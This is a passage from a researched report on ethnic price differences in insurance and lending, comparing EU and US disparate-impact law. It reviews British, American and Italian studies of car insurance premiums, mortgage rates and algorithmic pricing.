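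By this standard, the town's €200 surcharge is fair if claims are €200 higher in North, however many minority households live there. The insurer does not have to show that the surcharge is necessary or that no milder rule exists. A single price for everyone would be easier to object to, since households in South would pay more than they cost to insure.

The traditional standard also does not detect the proxy effect. In the worked example, this effect accounts for €12.50 of the €112.50 surcharge on people with low incomes. The price still matches the average cost at each income level, so a regulator who compares premiums with claims by income group will find nothing wrong.

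Willingness-to-pay pricing does worse under the same standard because it charges people different prices for the same risk. Maryland's insurance regulator banned this practice, known in the trade as price optimisation, in 2014, and regulators in a number of other states took a similar view. American insurance law can be stricter here than the EU directive because the objection does not depend on ethnicity.

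### What the federal government has withdrawn

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed federal agencies to stop bringing disparate impact cases and to rewrite their regulations, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court.

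The order's main objection is that any difference in outcomes creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination". That poorly describes the law after *Inclusive Communities*, which requires plaintiffs to prove that a particular policy caused the difference and lets defendants justify the policy. The advocacy group's defeat in 2016 suggests that defendants can win at the first step.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private claimants have been unable to sue under Title VI over unequal effects, but the Justice Department could still enforce its own regulations against such effects. A new rule the department issued in December 2025 ended that enforcement. The federal health department then issued its own rule, which KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*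 (2026) describes. These changes matter for hospitals and other recipients of federal funds, but hardly at all for an online shop.

On 14 January 2026 the housing department proposed deleting its disparate impact regulations and leaving the test to the courts (HUD 2026). The comment period ended on 13 February, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. HUD argues that its regulations have carried little weight since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes without deferring to an agency.

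HUD maintains that the deletion would not affect anyone's rights. *Inclusive Communities* would remain in force, and a borrower could still sue. But a borrower who cannot afford a lawyer depends on HUD to investigate, and Calkins and Walz report that since September 2025 the department has prioritized cases of intentional discrimination. They consider it extremely unlikely that HUD or the Justice Department will start new cases based on effects.

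The retreat may not last, because a later administration could restore HUD's regulations again. HUD adopted them in 2013 and narrowed them in 2020, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the narrower version before it took effect, and HUD restored the original in 2023.

### The dispute over credit

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has gone further than HUD, because it now denies that ECOA covers discriminatory effects. Since 1977, its Regulation B and the Federal Reserve's earlier version had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit. The old commentary followed the three steps from employment law. On 22 April 2026 the bureau published a rule, effective 21 July, that removes the test and states that ECOA does not provide for it.

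Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* explains that the bureau's main argument rests on the wording of the statute. The laws under which the Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact contained a phrase about results, such as "otherwise adversely affect" in the law on age discrimination in employment. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the bureau reads those words as referring to the lender's reasons. It concludes that the legislative history behind the 1977 regulation cannot supply words that Congress left out.

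The bureau also objects on constitutional grounds. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it fears that liability for effects may push lenders to balance race in their decisions, which could conflict with the guarantee of equal protection. A lender could try to avoid lawsuits by adjusting its prices until the groups' averages match, but the effects test does not require equal averages, and a lender that can justify its rule does not need to make such adjustments.

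The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), another nonprofit and two companies that test lending for discrimination sued on 27 May. NFHA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs* itself when describing barriers that operate to discriminate. Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it extended ECOA to race in 1976, and a Senate report from that year cites the case. In 1995 and 1997, Congress also declined to pass bills that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination.

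The point about *Griggs* is weaker than it looks. The words come from the Court's own description, while the employment statute it was applying also contains "otherwise adversely affect". The history helps the plaintiffs more. Unsuccessful bills prove little by themselves, since most bills fail, but Congress also amended ECOA several times in almost fifty years without changing the effects test. In *Inclusive Communities*, a similar argument succeeded partly because every federal appeals court to consider the question had already accepted disparate-impact claims in housing. The appeals courts have been less clear about credit. Husch Blackwell notes that one of them assumed without deciding that such claims exist, while the appeals court in Washington, D.C., where NFHA sued, expressly left the question open.

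Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog by lawyers who follow the industry, expects the district court and the appeals court in Washington to side with the plaintiffs if they reach the question. It expects the Supreme Court to be much more sceptical, which is plausible because the current Court prefers text over legislative history. The plaintiffs could also win on narrower grounds, for example because the bureau allowed only 32 days for comments. The rule would then go back to the bureau, and the meaning of ECOA would remain unsettled.

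A decision is some way off. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 and that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in the federal district court in Massachusetts, which had blocked HUD's 2020 rule. NCLC, one of the plaintiffs' legal representatives, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Neither court appears to have ruled by early December.

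A borrower can still bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA and ask a judge to reject the bureau's reading. But the Act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. Lenders would probably use this defence for loans they priced while the 2026 rule was in force, so a victory for the plaintiffs might help only later borrowers.

The new rule's commentary still forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies if a lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by a protected characteristic. A lender that chooses a postcode surcharge because it wants fewer Black borrowers remains liable. If a lender adopts the surcharge to predict defaults, later learns that it falls mainly on Black borrowers and keeps it, a claimant would struggle to prove that intention.

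The change may already have affected how lenders check their prices. The two companies among the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, say in the complaint that they have lost work as lenders reorganise in response to the rule, though they have an interest in presenting the effect as large. Husch Blackwell, which advises lenders, recommends that lenders keep monitoring their results by group because they still face risk under housing and state law.

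### States that still look at effects

States can apply their own credit laws however the CFPB interprets ECOA. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those with strong statutes. New York's law covers "the fixing of the rates" of credit. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that a decision with a disparate impact may still be illegal. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would continue to enforce civil rights law in lending and housing (NFHA, 2026).

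The more original changes concern insurance. A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers from using external consumer data, or algorithms based on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, ethnic origin and several other characteristics. Its examples of external data include credit scores, locations, purchasing habits and home ownership, which are the most useful proxies for those characteristics.

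Colorado also changed the meaning of unfair discrimination. Under its law, an insurer violates the ban if its data are correlated with a protected characteristic and produce a disproportionately negative outcome for the group that "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses. An insurer can still defend a price with its claims data, but showing that premiums match claims on average may no longer be enough. It is unclear from the statute whether this phrase prohibits the €12.50 due to proxying in the worked example, or allows the whole €112.50 because low-income customers really do cost that much more.

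The state's Regulation 10-1-1 requires insurers to have written policies, senior managers who are responsible for the models, an inventory of external data and a procedure for testing for unfair discrimination. It applied first to life insurers, and an amended version has covered private car and health insurers since October 2025. But the Colorado Division of Insurance does not appear to have adopted standards for the quantitative tests, although it published a draft for life insurers in 2023. A car insurer in Colorado must therefore test its prices without knowing how large a gap the regulator will accept.

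New York's insurance regulator took a similar course in 2024, when it issued a circular letter explaining how it interprets existing law. Under the letter, an insurer should check whether using external data or artificial intelligence to set prices would disproportionately disadvantage a protected group before it does so. If it would, the insurer should look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Even if it finds one, it should search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would still meet its business needs, and document the search.

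These are the three steps from *Griggs*, but the insurer carries out all of them and no customer has to sue. As in Europe, the insurer must search for an alternative. But it has little incentive to search hard, so a lot depends on how closely the regulator reads the documents.

For ordinary retail prices, state legislators have focused on disclosure. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set the price they see. The bookshop's customers would not learn from this notice what anyone else pays.

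Legislators in several states have also proposed banning the use of data about protected characteristics to personalise prices. A ban limited to such data would still let a shop set prices by postcode. A broader ban could also cover data that reveal a protected characteristic when combined, but courts would then have to decide how closely the combined data must be linked to the characteristic, much as they do with proxies in Europe.

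### The €200 surcharge under both systems

Suppose sellers in the invented town charge customers in North, where minority households are more likely to live, an extra €200 a year, and none of them does so because of ethnicity.

| Product and reason | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Car insurance, claims €200 higher in North | Possible indirect discrimination; the insurer can probably justify it with good claims data | Usually lawful under state insurance law; Colorado and New York require further checks for some data and models |
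| Car insurance, claims equal | Possible indirect discrimination; the insurer has to defend its wish for profit | Usually unfair discrimination under state insurance law, whatever the customers' ethnicity |
| Mortgage, losses higher in North | Possible indirect discrimination; the lender has to show that no milder rule would do | Possible disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act; the borrower has to prove that a milder rule would do |
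| Car loan, losses higher in North | Same test as for the mortgage | Federal claim in dispute since the CFPB's new rule; some state laws allow one |
| Online subscription, costs equal | Possible indirect discrimination; the shop has to defend its wish for profit | No general federal claim without intent; few options under most state laws |

EU and US law differ most over the online subscription. In the EU, a minority customer can ask a court to weigh the shop's profit against the harm to the group, while in most of the United States the shop would not have to give any reason for its price.

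The result reverses for car insurance when claims are equal. An American regulator can object on behalf of every household in North, whatever its ethnicity, because the insurer charges them more for the same risk. The EU directive applies only if the surcharge disadvantages an ethnic group.

Many US states require car insurers to file their rates and supporting data with the regulator, often in public, so outsiders can sometimes see how much a postcode adds to the premium. A European customer would normally have to collect quotes to find that out. However, the US filings rarely record customers' ethnicity, so they usually don't show how premiums differ between ethnic groups.

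## Do ethnic minorities pay more for insurance, and does risk explain it?

In Britain, car insurance costs more in areas where more residents belong to ethnic minorities. Most of the difference disappears among customers whose claims insurers expect to cost the same. But the largest British study measures risk by those same expectations, so it cannot show whether they contain a proxy effect.

### Test quotes and household budgets

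Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with debt and consumer problems, started the British dispute in March 2022 with two comparisons. The first used the budgets of 18,000 people who had sought its debt advice in 2021. Among them, people of colour paid £250 a year more for car insurance than white people, whatever their gender, age and income.

For the second comparison, the consultancy Europe Economics requested 649 quotes for six invented customers in eight postcodes, keeping most details, such as the car and the job, the same. Quotes were at least £280 a year higher in postcodes where people of colour made up more than half of the residents than in the postcode where they made up the smallest share.

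Everyone in a high-priced postcode faces the higher price, whatever their ethnicity, as in the invented town. According to the charity, 26% of people of colour in England live in areas as diverse as those with the high quotes, compared with 2% of white people, but about three in ten residents of those areas are white. The charity estimated that people of colour could be paying an extra £213 million a year, but this assumes that a handful of postcodes represent every diverse area in the country.

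Citizens Advice tested whether crime, deprivation, road accidents or population density explained the gap and concluded that they did not. But eight postcodes are too few to settle this, because four risk factors and ethnicity all vary between them and several different explanations would fit the same quotes. In one pair, the average quote in a mostly minority area with little crime was more than double that in a largely white area with much more crime. This shows that crime alone does not determine the price, but insurers never claimed that it did.

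BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2024. Zafar's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* describes how the team collected quotes for one driver profile at 6,000 English addresses. After accounting for crime and accidents, the team found that quotes were 33% higher in the most ethnically diverse areas than in the least diverse. A 30-year-old teacher with a Ford Fiesta would pay £1,975 on average in Princes End, near Birmingham, and £2,796 in nearby Great Bridge, which has similar crime and accident scores but a larger minority population.

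Insurers object that invented customers can set off their fraud checks, which may raise the quote. That could inflate every price in the test, but it would distort the comparison only if the checks raised quotes more in diverse areas. A bigger problem is that an average quote includes offers that hardly anyone would accept. People tend to buy one of the cheapest policies they are offered, so the difference in what they pay may be much smaller than an £800 gap between average quotes suggests.

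Household budgets avoid this problem because they record what people pay. Citizens Advice's follow-up a year later, *People of colour still paying £250 more on car insurance*, again found a gap, of £248.71. In 2024 the charity analysed data on 20,495 debt clients and found a gap of £307 after controlling for gender, age, income and disability.

But the budgets contain no data on claims, and the 2024 analysis did not control for where people lived. People from ethnic minorities more often live in cities, where premiums are higher for everyone, so the £307 includes the effect of city living on premiums. People who seek debt advice are also not typical drivers.

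### The same driver in richer and poorer areas

Researchers at the University of Bristol collected more than 1,000 car insurance quotes for a single 40-year-old woman with a five-year-old hatchback, changing only her address. They found that she would pay 29 to 48% more in the most deprived areas. Deegan (2025) reports in *Driving Change*, a paper for the campaign group that commissioned the research, that local crime, collisions and the age of the population were among the factors that affected the price. The researchers could not link the remaining surcharge of 15 to 20% to the risk factors they tested.

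This study isolates the effect of place by keeping the driver the same, so ethnicity matters only through who lives in the deprived areas. Evans and Davies (2026) surveyed 1,040 low-income households in Britain for *Paying more for less*. Among respondents with motor insurance, the odds of living in the most deprived 40% of areas were 7.2 times as high for Asian respondents as for white respondents, and 3.4 times as high for Black respondents, after adjusting for age, housing tenure and other characteristics.

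Odds ratios above 1 look larger than the corresponding ratios of probabilities. If 40% of white policyholders lived in deprived areas, the odds ratio of 7.2 would imply that 83% of comparable Asian policyholders did, about twice the share. The samples of minority households were also small. Still, a surcharge for deprived areas clearly falls more heavily on these groups because a larger share of them live there, which is a composition effect.

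Evans and Davies estimate the surcharge at £153 a year for the low-income policyholders who pay it. The Bristol team's figure for 2022 was £239, but they attribute the fall mainly to a switch from test quotes to larger industry datasets. In those datasets, figures from the FCA, the British financial regulator, show that insurers expect claims to cost 29% more in the most deprived two fifths of areas than in the middle-ranking area.

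### The regulator's six million policies

Unlike the charity and the university, the FCA could see what insurers charged and what they expected to pay out. Its researchers, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, published *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales* in December 2025. They started with 12.6 million records of policies between 2019 and early 2024, from insurers with 57% of the market. They removed cancelled policies, policies for several cars, addresses outside England and Wales and unusable records, which left 6.1 million.

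Insurers do not record ethnicity, so the researchers matched each policy to the 2021 census figures for its neighbourhood, an area of roughly 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They then fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how the premium changes with each variable while the others stay the same. In simplified form it is

ln(premium) = *a* + 0.832 × ln(expected claims cost) + 0.178 × minority share + other terms + area term

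The minority share runs from 0 to 1. The model also includes the customer's age group, whether the area is urban, how long the customer has held the policy, whether it renewed automatically, and the insurer and type of policy. It is a mixed-effects model, which means it combines general effects with random differences between places, here a separate adjustment for each of 33,647 neighbourhoods. The model accounts for about 83% of the variation in the logarithm of the premium.

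The model uses the logarithm of the premium, so its coefficients can be read as percentage changes. If the expected claims cost doubles, the premium rises by about 78%. Premiums are about 19% higher in an entirely minority neighbourhood than in an entirely white one that is alike in everything else the model includes. To illustrate the result, the researchers estimated what the average premium in each of seven places would be if all residents were white and nothing else changed.

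| Place | Minority share | Average premium | Unexplained, in the study's city figures | Unexplained, from the coefficient of 0.178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 | £4 |
| Milton Keynes | 19% | £455 | £12 | £15 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 | £20 |
| Bristol | 22% | £515 | £14 | £20 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 | £38 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 | £50 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 | £46 |

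The last column is calculated from the coefficient in *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues. For Luton it is £627 × (1 − e^(−0.178 × 0.43)), or £46, well above the £28 that the FCA has publicised. The researchers do not reconcile the two figures. Both are much smaller than the difference of almost £300 that they found for Luton without adjusting for risk.

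### Why the gap shrinks

The gap shrinks mainly because insurers expect higher claims costs in neighbourhoods with more minority residents, and expected claims costs largely determine premiums, explaining more of the variation than any other variable in the model. These costs rise strongly with recorded crime and the share of residents on low incomes, both of which tend to be higher in the cities where minorities more often live.

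The risks are at least partly real. Deegan, who campaigns for lower premiums in poor areas, cites Transport for London figures showing that people in the most deprived 30% of London's postcodes are almost twice as likely to be killed or injured on the road as people in the least deprived 30%. Injury compensation is the largest part of a motor premium.

The FCA's figures also fit the Bristol estimates quite well. In the regression, a 29% higher expected claims cost goes with a premium about 24% higher, and Evans and Davies assumed 22.5% when they calculated the £153.

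The 15 to 20% that the Bristol team could not explain may therefore be part of what the FCA counts as risk. The team tested public data such as crime and collisions, but an insurer's estimate can also include local repair prices, fraudulent claims, uninsured drivers and its own claims history in the area. An insurer's model can fully account for a surcharge that public data cannot explain, even if nobody outside the insurer knows whether the model is right.

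### What explains the remainder?

Writing as the FCA's interim director of insurance, Reynolds says in *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity* that the regulator does not know what causes the remaining difference and probably cannot know. Motoring convictions may affect the premium without being included in the expected claims cost. Insurers may also spread their fixed costs unevenly, or charge more where they have too few customers to estimate the risk well.

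The area term does not rule out such causes, because the model assumes that the term is unrelated to the minority share. Any omitted local cost that rises with that share is therefore counted in the 0.178. The £28 or £46 may partly reflect ordinary costs, higher profit margins in places where people compare fewer offers, or both. The FCA had no figures for insurers' operating costs and could not calculate their margins.

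The study may also understate the unexplained gap. Based on where customers live, an estimated 12% of those in the cleaned data belong to an ethnic minority, compared with 18% of the population. Minorities may own fewer cars, but they may also buy more often from insurers outside the sample, although the researchers had no evidence of this. If those insurers charge minority areas more for the same risk, the true gap is larger than the study found.

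Studies of premiums leave out people who have given up their insurance. Deegan reports that the share of Black adults and adults of mixed ethnicity with motor insurance fell between 2022 and 2024. If some of them gave it up because of high prices, the average premium among those still insured understates the burden on these groups.

### Expected claims can hide a proxy effect

The FCA's method can detect a price difference between customers with the same expected claims cost, but not a proxy effect within that cost. In the worked example of the insurer with 1,000 customers, everyone pays their expected claims cost, so a regression that controls for that cost would find no unexplained gap. It would miss both the proxy effect of €3.75 and the one of about €27.70 that arises when the insurer uses the messaging app.

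The £28 difference in Luton therefore comes on top of any proxy effect in the insurers' cost models, so it is not an upper limit on proxying. The proxy effect could be zero or much larger than £28. The study provides no evidence of its size because the researchers did not have the insurers' algorithms or their full list of rating factors.

British insurers price by detailed location and many other variables, which together may predict ethnicity fairly well. But their risk data may also be good enough to account for any difference in the cost of insuring each ethnic group, in which case there would be no proxy effect.

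### Do the actual claims match?

Barakov and colleagues wanted to repeat the regression with the claims insurers had paid, but could not because 53% of the values were missing or zero. A zero is often correct, since most drivers make no claim in a given year, but some zeros may stand for claims the insurer had not yet settled or did not report.

The other 47% are also puzzling, because it would be surprising if nearly half of all policies led to a payment within a year. The researchers suspected that insurers had interpreted their instructions differently, and thought this most likely for actual claims.

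The researchers could compare averages. Expected claims exceeded actual claims by roughly the same amount whatever the minority share, except in the most diverse tenth of neighbourhoods, where the excess was slightly larger. They attribute this exception mostly to outliers. The excess fell as a percentage of expected claims as the minority share rose. On these figures, insurers did not overestimate costs proportionally more in diverse areas than elsewhere.

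When the researchers removed the zeros, the pattern reversed, and actual claims rose faster than expected claims as the minority share increased. They took this as a sign that claims in diverse areas are larger when they occur, which would be consistent with higher premiums. But an average without the zeros measures the size of a claim and ignores how many drivers make one. If ten of 100 drivers each claim £3,000, the expected cost is £300 per driver, while the average without zeros is £3,000.

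Comparing expected with actual claims can show that an insurer overestimates a group's costs. But even perfect claims data would not show whether a variable predicts those costs partly because it is a proxy for ethnicity.

### Insurers and critics since the FCA's study

The insurers' basic position has not changed since 2022. Zafar quotes Jonathan Fong of the Association of British Insurers, the industry's trade body, saying that its members do not and cannot use ethnicity to set prices. Direct Line, a large insurer, says that two people of different ethnicities with the same postcode and risk profile would pay the same.

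This answers an accusation of direct discrimination but not of indirect discrimination. The FCA's finding that risk explains most of the gap would help an insurer only when it had to justify its prices. The regulator had also asked major insurers how they ensured their pricing was lawful, and saw no indication of illegal discrimination in their answers.

In a July 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Citizens Advice welcomed the regulator's research and largely accepted that risk explained most of the differences, but complained that no action had followed. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up, dated 6 July 2026* (2026), the charity had proposed vouchers to help low-income households pay for motor insurance, but neither of the government's two advisory groups took this up. The charity also fears that more personalised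 pricing with artificial intelligence will widen the differences, though it has not yet studied this in detail.

The consumer organisation Which? wrote to the same committee that month. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Which? on consumer finance oral evidence follow-up* (2026) summarises the organisation's view that the FCA's interventions in insurance have been too narrow, and that Parliament should restrict the use of factors unrelated to risk. Such a law would limit willingness-to-pay pricing but would not remove a proxy effect in the cost model, because an insurer can present every variable in that model as a measure of risk.

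Deegan's campaign group, Fair By Design, does not want insurers to abandon risk-based pricing either. It asks them to share anonymised claims totals and accept independent audits, and suggests that the government fund discounts for poor households in high-risk areas. The FCA prefers to reduce claims. The two approaches are compatible, but reducing thefts and collisions would lower premiums without showing whether the prices were fair.

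The remaining disagreement is therefore more about who should pay for risks that people in poor areas can do little to change, and less about the size of the gap. An audit of the cost models could still reopen the factual question.

### An American attempt to measure the proxy effect

In 2007, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to measure a proxy effect inside a cost model. Its report *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* examined scores that car insurers calculate from people's credit records. Five insurers supplied data on policies and claims from 2000 and 2001, and the FTC got data on customers' race and ethnicity mainly from Social Security records.

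People with lower scores cost insurers more in claims, even after allowing for other rating factors, and this was true within each ethnic group. Black and Hispanic customers were heavily over-represented among the lowest scores. Adding the score to a model raised the average predicted cost of Black customers by 10% and of Hispanic customers by 4.2%, and lowered it for white and Asian customers.

To measure the proxy effect, the FTC re-estimated the score's weight in a model that included race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. With the new weight, the score raised predicted costs by 8.9% for Black customers, down from 10.0%, and by 3.5% for Hispanic customers, down from 4.2%. The differences of 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points are the part of the increase that came from the score acting as a proxy for ethnicity or income. For Black customers, this is about a ninth of the original increase,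 the same proportion as in the worked example with income alone.

By this measure, most of the burden came from the unequal distribution of scores, which is a composition effect. The FTC also tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims equally well with smaller differences between the groups. One commissioner dissented, and consumer groups objected that insurers had provided the data voluntarily and could influence what the agency saw.

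The result is almost twenty years old and concerns one variable, so it does not show how large the effect would be in a current model with hundreds of variables. But it shows that a regulator can measure the effect if it has individual claims data and customers' ethnicity. The FCA had no information on ethnicity.

### Premiums and payouts by ZIP code

American studies of insurance and location have produced conflicting results. *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (Fabris, Mishler and colleagues, 2021) summarises two of them. In 1998 Harrington and Niehaus examined whether insurers in Missouri earned higher profits in ZIP codes (US postcodes) with more minority residents, and found no evidence of racial discrimination. In 2007 Ong and Stoll collected 836 quotes that differed only in ZIP code. After accounting for risk, they still found higher quotes where more residents were poor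 or Black.

The news organisation ProPublica published the best-known comparison in 2017. It compared quotes for one safe driver with the average amount that insurers had paid out per insured car in each ZIP code in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas. According to Barry and Charpentier, it found overall that liability premiums were 10% higher on average in ZIP codes associated with minorities. In Illinois, 33 of the 34 insurers charged at least 10% more in mostly minority ZIP codes than in white ones with similar payouts. The differences were less widespread in California, which regulates premiums strictly.

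ProPublica used actual payouts rather than insurers' forecasts, so inflated forecasts could not make a price gap look justified. Insurers rejected this method, saying that it compared the price for one driver with payouts for all drivers in a ZIP code, and that industry-wide payouts may differ from any one company's.

The first objection is serious. Two ZIP codes can have the same average payout even if one has safe roads and many young drivers while the other has dangerous roads and mostly older drivers. A careful 30-year-old is riskier to insure in the second. If minority areas more often resembled the second ZIP code, ProPublica's method would find a gap even where the insurer had charged correctly for risk. The objection does not show that they did, and the pattern would have to hold across many ZIP codes to explain the whole result.

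In 2026 Huang and Hooker used the Illinois data to estimate that premiums were $34 to $158 a year higher in minority ZIP codes than in white ones at comparable risk. They present this as an illustration of their method, not as a judgment on any insurer.

### Birthplace in Italian quotes

Italian insurers ask drivers where they were born, so researchers could test a variable much closer to ethnicity than a postcode. Fabris and colleagues entered 2,160 invented driver profiles into a price comparison website in July 2020 and collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies. For each combination of age, city, car, mileage and claims record, they changed only the birthplace and the gender. They also repeated some searches to see how much prices varied by chance.

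They compared the average of the five cheapest quotes for each profile. In the median case, a driver born in Ghana paid €84 a year more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. The difference was €78 for a driver born in Laos, €53 for Naples and €39 for Romania. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos paid €1,000 more. Gender made no systematic difference, although it changed some individual quotes.

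The researchers had no claims data, so they could not test directly whether the surcharges reflected risk. That explanation is hard to believe for Laos, because only 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy, too few for an insurer to estimate their accident rate. The researchers suggest that someone chose how to treat such birthplaces, perhaps without realising the effect. Four of the nine companies did not appear to use birthplace or gender, which weakens any argument that an insurer needs them.

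Italian authorities had already tried to end the practice. A Tunisian citizen who had lived in Italy since 1992 sued an insurer in 2010 over a 30% surcharge based on his citizenship. One company told the national anti-discrimination office that it used birthplace as a proxy for the country where a driver had obtained a licence. The office was not persuaded and in 2012 recommended equal premiums for Italians and foreigners. In 2014 the insurance regulator asked companies to stop using country of birth, but the request was not binding.

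Birthplace can be a poor proxy for where customers learned to drive, the factor the company uses to explain the surcharge. Someone who came to Italy as a baby and learned to drive there pays it, while someone born in Milan who learned abroad does not. Insurers can ask customers directly where they learned to drive.

Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 searches and still found surcharges. The median difference between a driver born in Morocco and one born in Milan was €125 for the cheapest quote and €252 for the average of the five cheapest. For a driver born in China, the differences were €103 and €128. Identical searches gave prices within €5 98% of the time, so chance cannot explain these differences. The two audits used different countries of birth and driver profiles, so their results do not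 show whether the surcharges had grown.

The second audit also tested education and employment. Based on the average of the five cheapest quotes, drivers without a qualification were quoted a median of €99 more than drivers with a master's degree, and jobseekers a median of €22 more than employees. For the cheapest quote alone, both median differences were zero. Customers who took the best offer therefore usually avoided a surcharge for low education or unemployment, but in most cases they still paid more if they were born in Morocco or China.

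## What has been found in loans, online shops and ride-hailing?

The British motor insurance study could not rule out a proxy effect inside insurers' own cost estimates. American mortgages allow a cleaner test, because the lender often does not bear the risk of default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under government control, buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against losses. They charge lenders for this guarantee mainly according to the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both measures, the guarantee costs the lender the same, so default risk cannot explain a difference in their interest rates.

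### American mortgage rates after allowing for risk

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) compared such borrowers in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more on loans to buy a home, and 3.6 more when refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, that is about $237 and $108 a year. The working paper put the total extra interest at $765 million a year. The version published in 2022 also covered loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency. It put the total at over $450 million and found that the gap was widest in neighbourhoods with many minority residents.

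The gap at online lenders was similar to that at other lenders on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller on some FHA loans. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that pricing algorithms may charge more where competition is weak, or to borrowers who seldom compare offers. Either practice would base prices on borrowers' willingness to pay.

The design rules out default risk as an explanation, but not income. If people with less money have less time to compare lenders, part of the gap could reflect income differences between the groups. The researchers argue that only creditworthiness can legally justify such a gap. That argument depends on the law prohibiting unequal effects, and the federal credit regulator has since abandoned the view that the main credit statute does so.

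The interest rate is also only part of what a mortgage costs. American borrowers can pay a sum upfront, known as discount points, in return for a lower rate. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021), Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo found that Black and Hispanic borrowers with FHA loans paid higher rates but fewer points, and that the two differences offset each other. Lenders offered every group the same choice between points and rates. A household with little cash left after the deposit may have to choose the higher rate, in which case the rate gap partly reflects wealth. This result does not settle the question for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but it is a good reason not to assume that a higher rate is always an overcharge.

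### Better default predictions can widen the gap

A lender that replaces a simple formula with machine learning may change the rates that different ethnic groups pay, even if it never uses ethnicity. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on American mortgages with both kinds of model. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch. In a model of a competitive credit market, machine learning increased the differences in the rates lenders would charge, both between and within groups.

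They give two reasons why this could happen. A machine-learning model can combine permitted variables to reconstruct ethnicity, which they call triangulation, so that those variables together act as a proxy for it. The model can also be flexible enough to capture relationships a simple formula would miss, such as a default risk that rises steeply only below a certain credit score.

Flexibility alone can widen the gap in predicted default rates between ethnic groups. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of borrowers with high, middle and low credit scores, whose true default rates are 2%, 3% and 7% whatever their ethnicity. A straight line fitted to these rates predicts 1.5%, 4% and 6.5%, while a flexible model predicts all three correctly. Suppose also that a fifth of borrowers belong to the minority, and that 10% of these have high scores, 20% middle and 70% low. Switching to the flexible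 model raises the minority's average predicted default rate from 5.5% to 5.7% and lowers the majority's from about 3.63% to 3.58%. There is no proxy effect, because ethnicity makes no difference at any given score. The composition effect grows because the straight line understates the risk of a low score.

Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the change in rates to flexibility. In their simulation, better prediction would probably also lead lenders to approve more borrowers in every group, even though average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. Someone who gets a loan for the first time at a high rate may be better off and still raise the group's average rate. However, Fuster and colleagues calculated these rates using loans that lenders had already granted, so their study is weaker evidence about prices than a record of what borrowers paid.

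### British mortgages

The newest of the three mortgage studies found almost no ethnic gap. In *An empirical analysis of pricing differences by demographic characteristics*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues (2025) at the FCA matched lenders' records with a survey that asks people about their ethnicity, which gave them 12,296 mortgages taken out between April 2015 and May 2023.

Borrowers from minority ethnic groups paid interest rates one basis point lower than white British borrowers, a saving of about £20 a year on a £200,000 loan. "Minority ethnic" here means anyone who is not white British, including white Polish immigrants. The minority ethnic borrowers also had higher household incomes, larger loans and higher lender fees. Borrowers can often get a lower rate by paying a higher fee, as with American points, so the difference in rates does not show which group paid less overall.

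The data cover only people who got a mortgage, which makes the higher incomes less surprising. If lenders turned away poorer minority applicants, the remaining minority borrowers would have a higher average income. British lenders usually give everyone who qualifies for a mortgage product the same rate, so ethnic differences are more likely to appear in who qualifies than in what borrowers pay. The researchers saw which mortgages people took out but not which were available to them, and they do not rule out unequal access.

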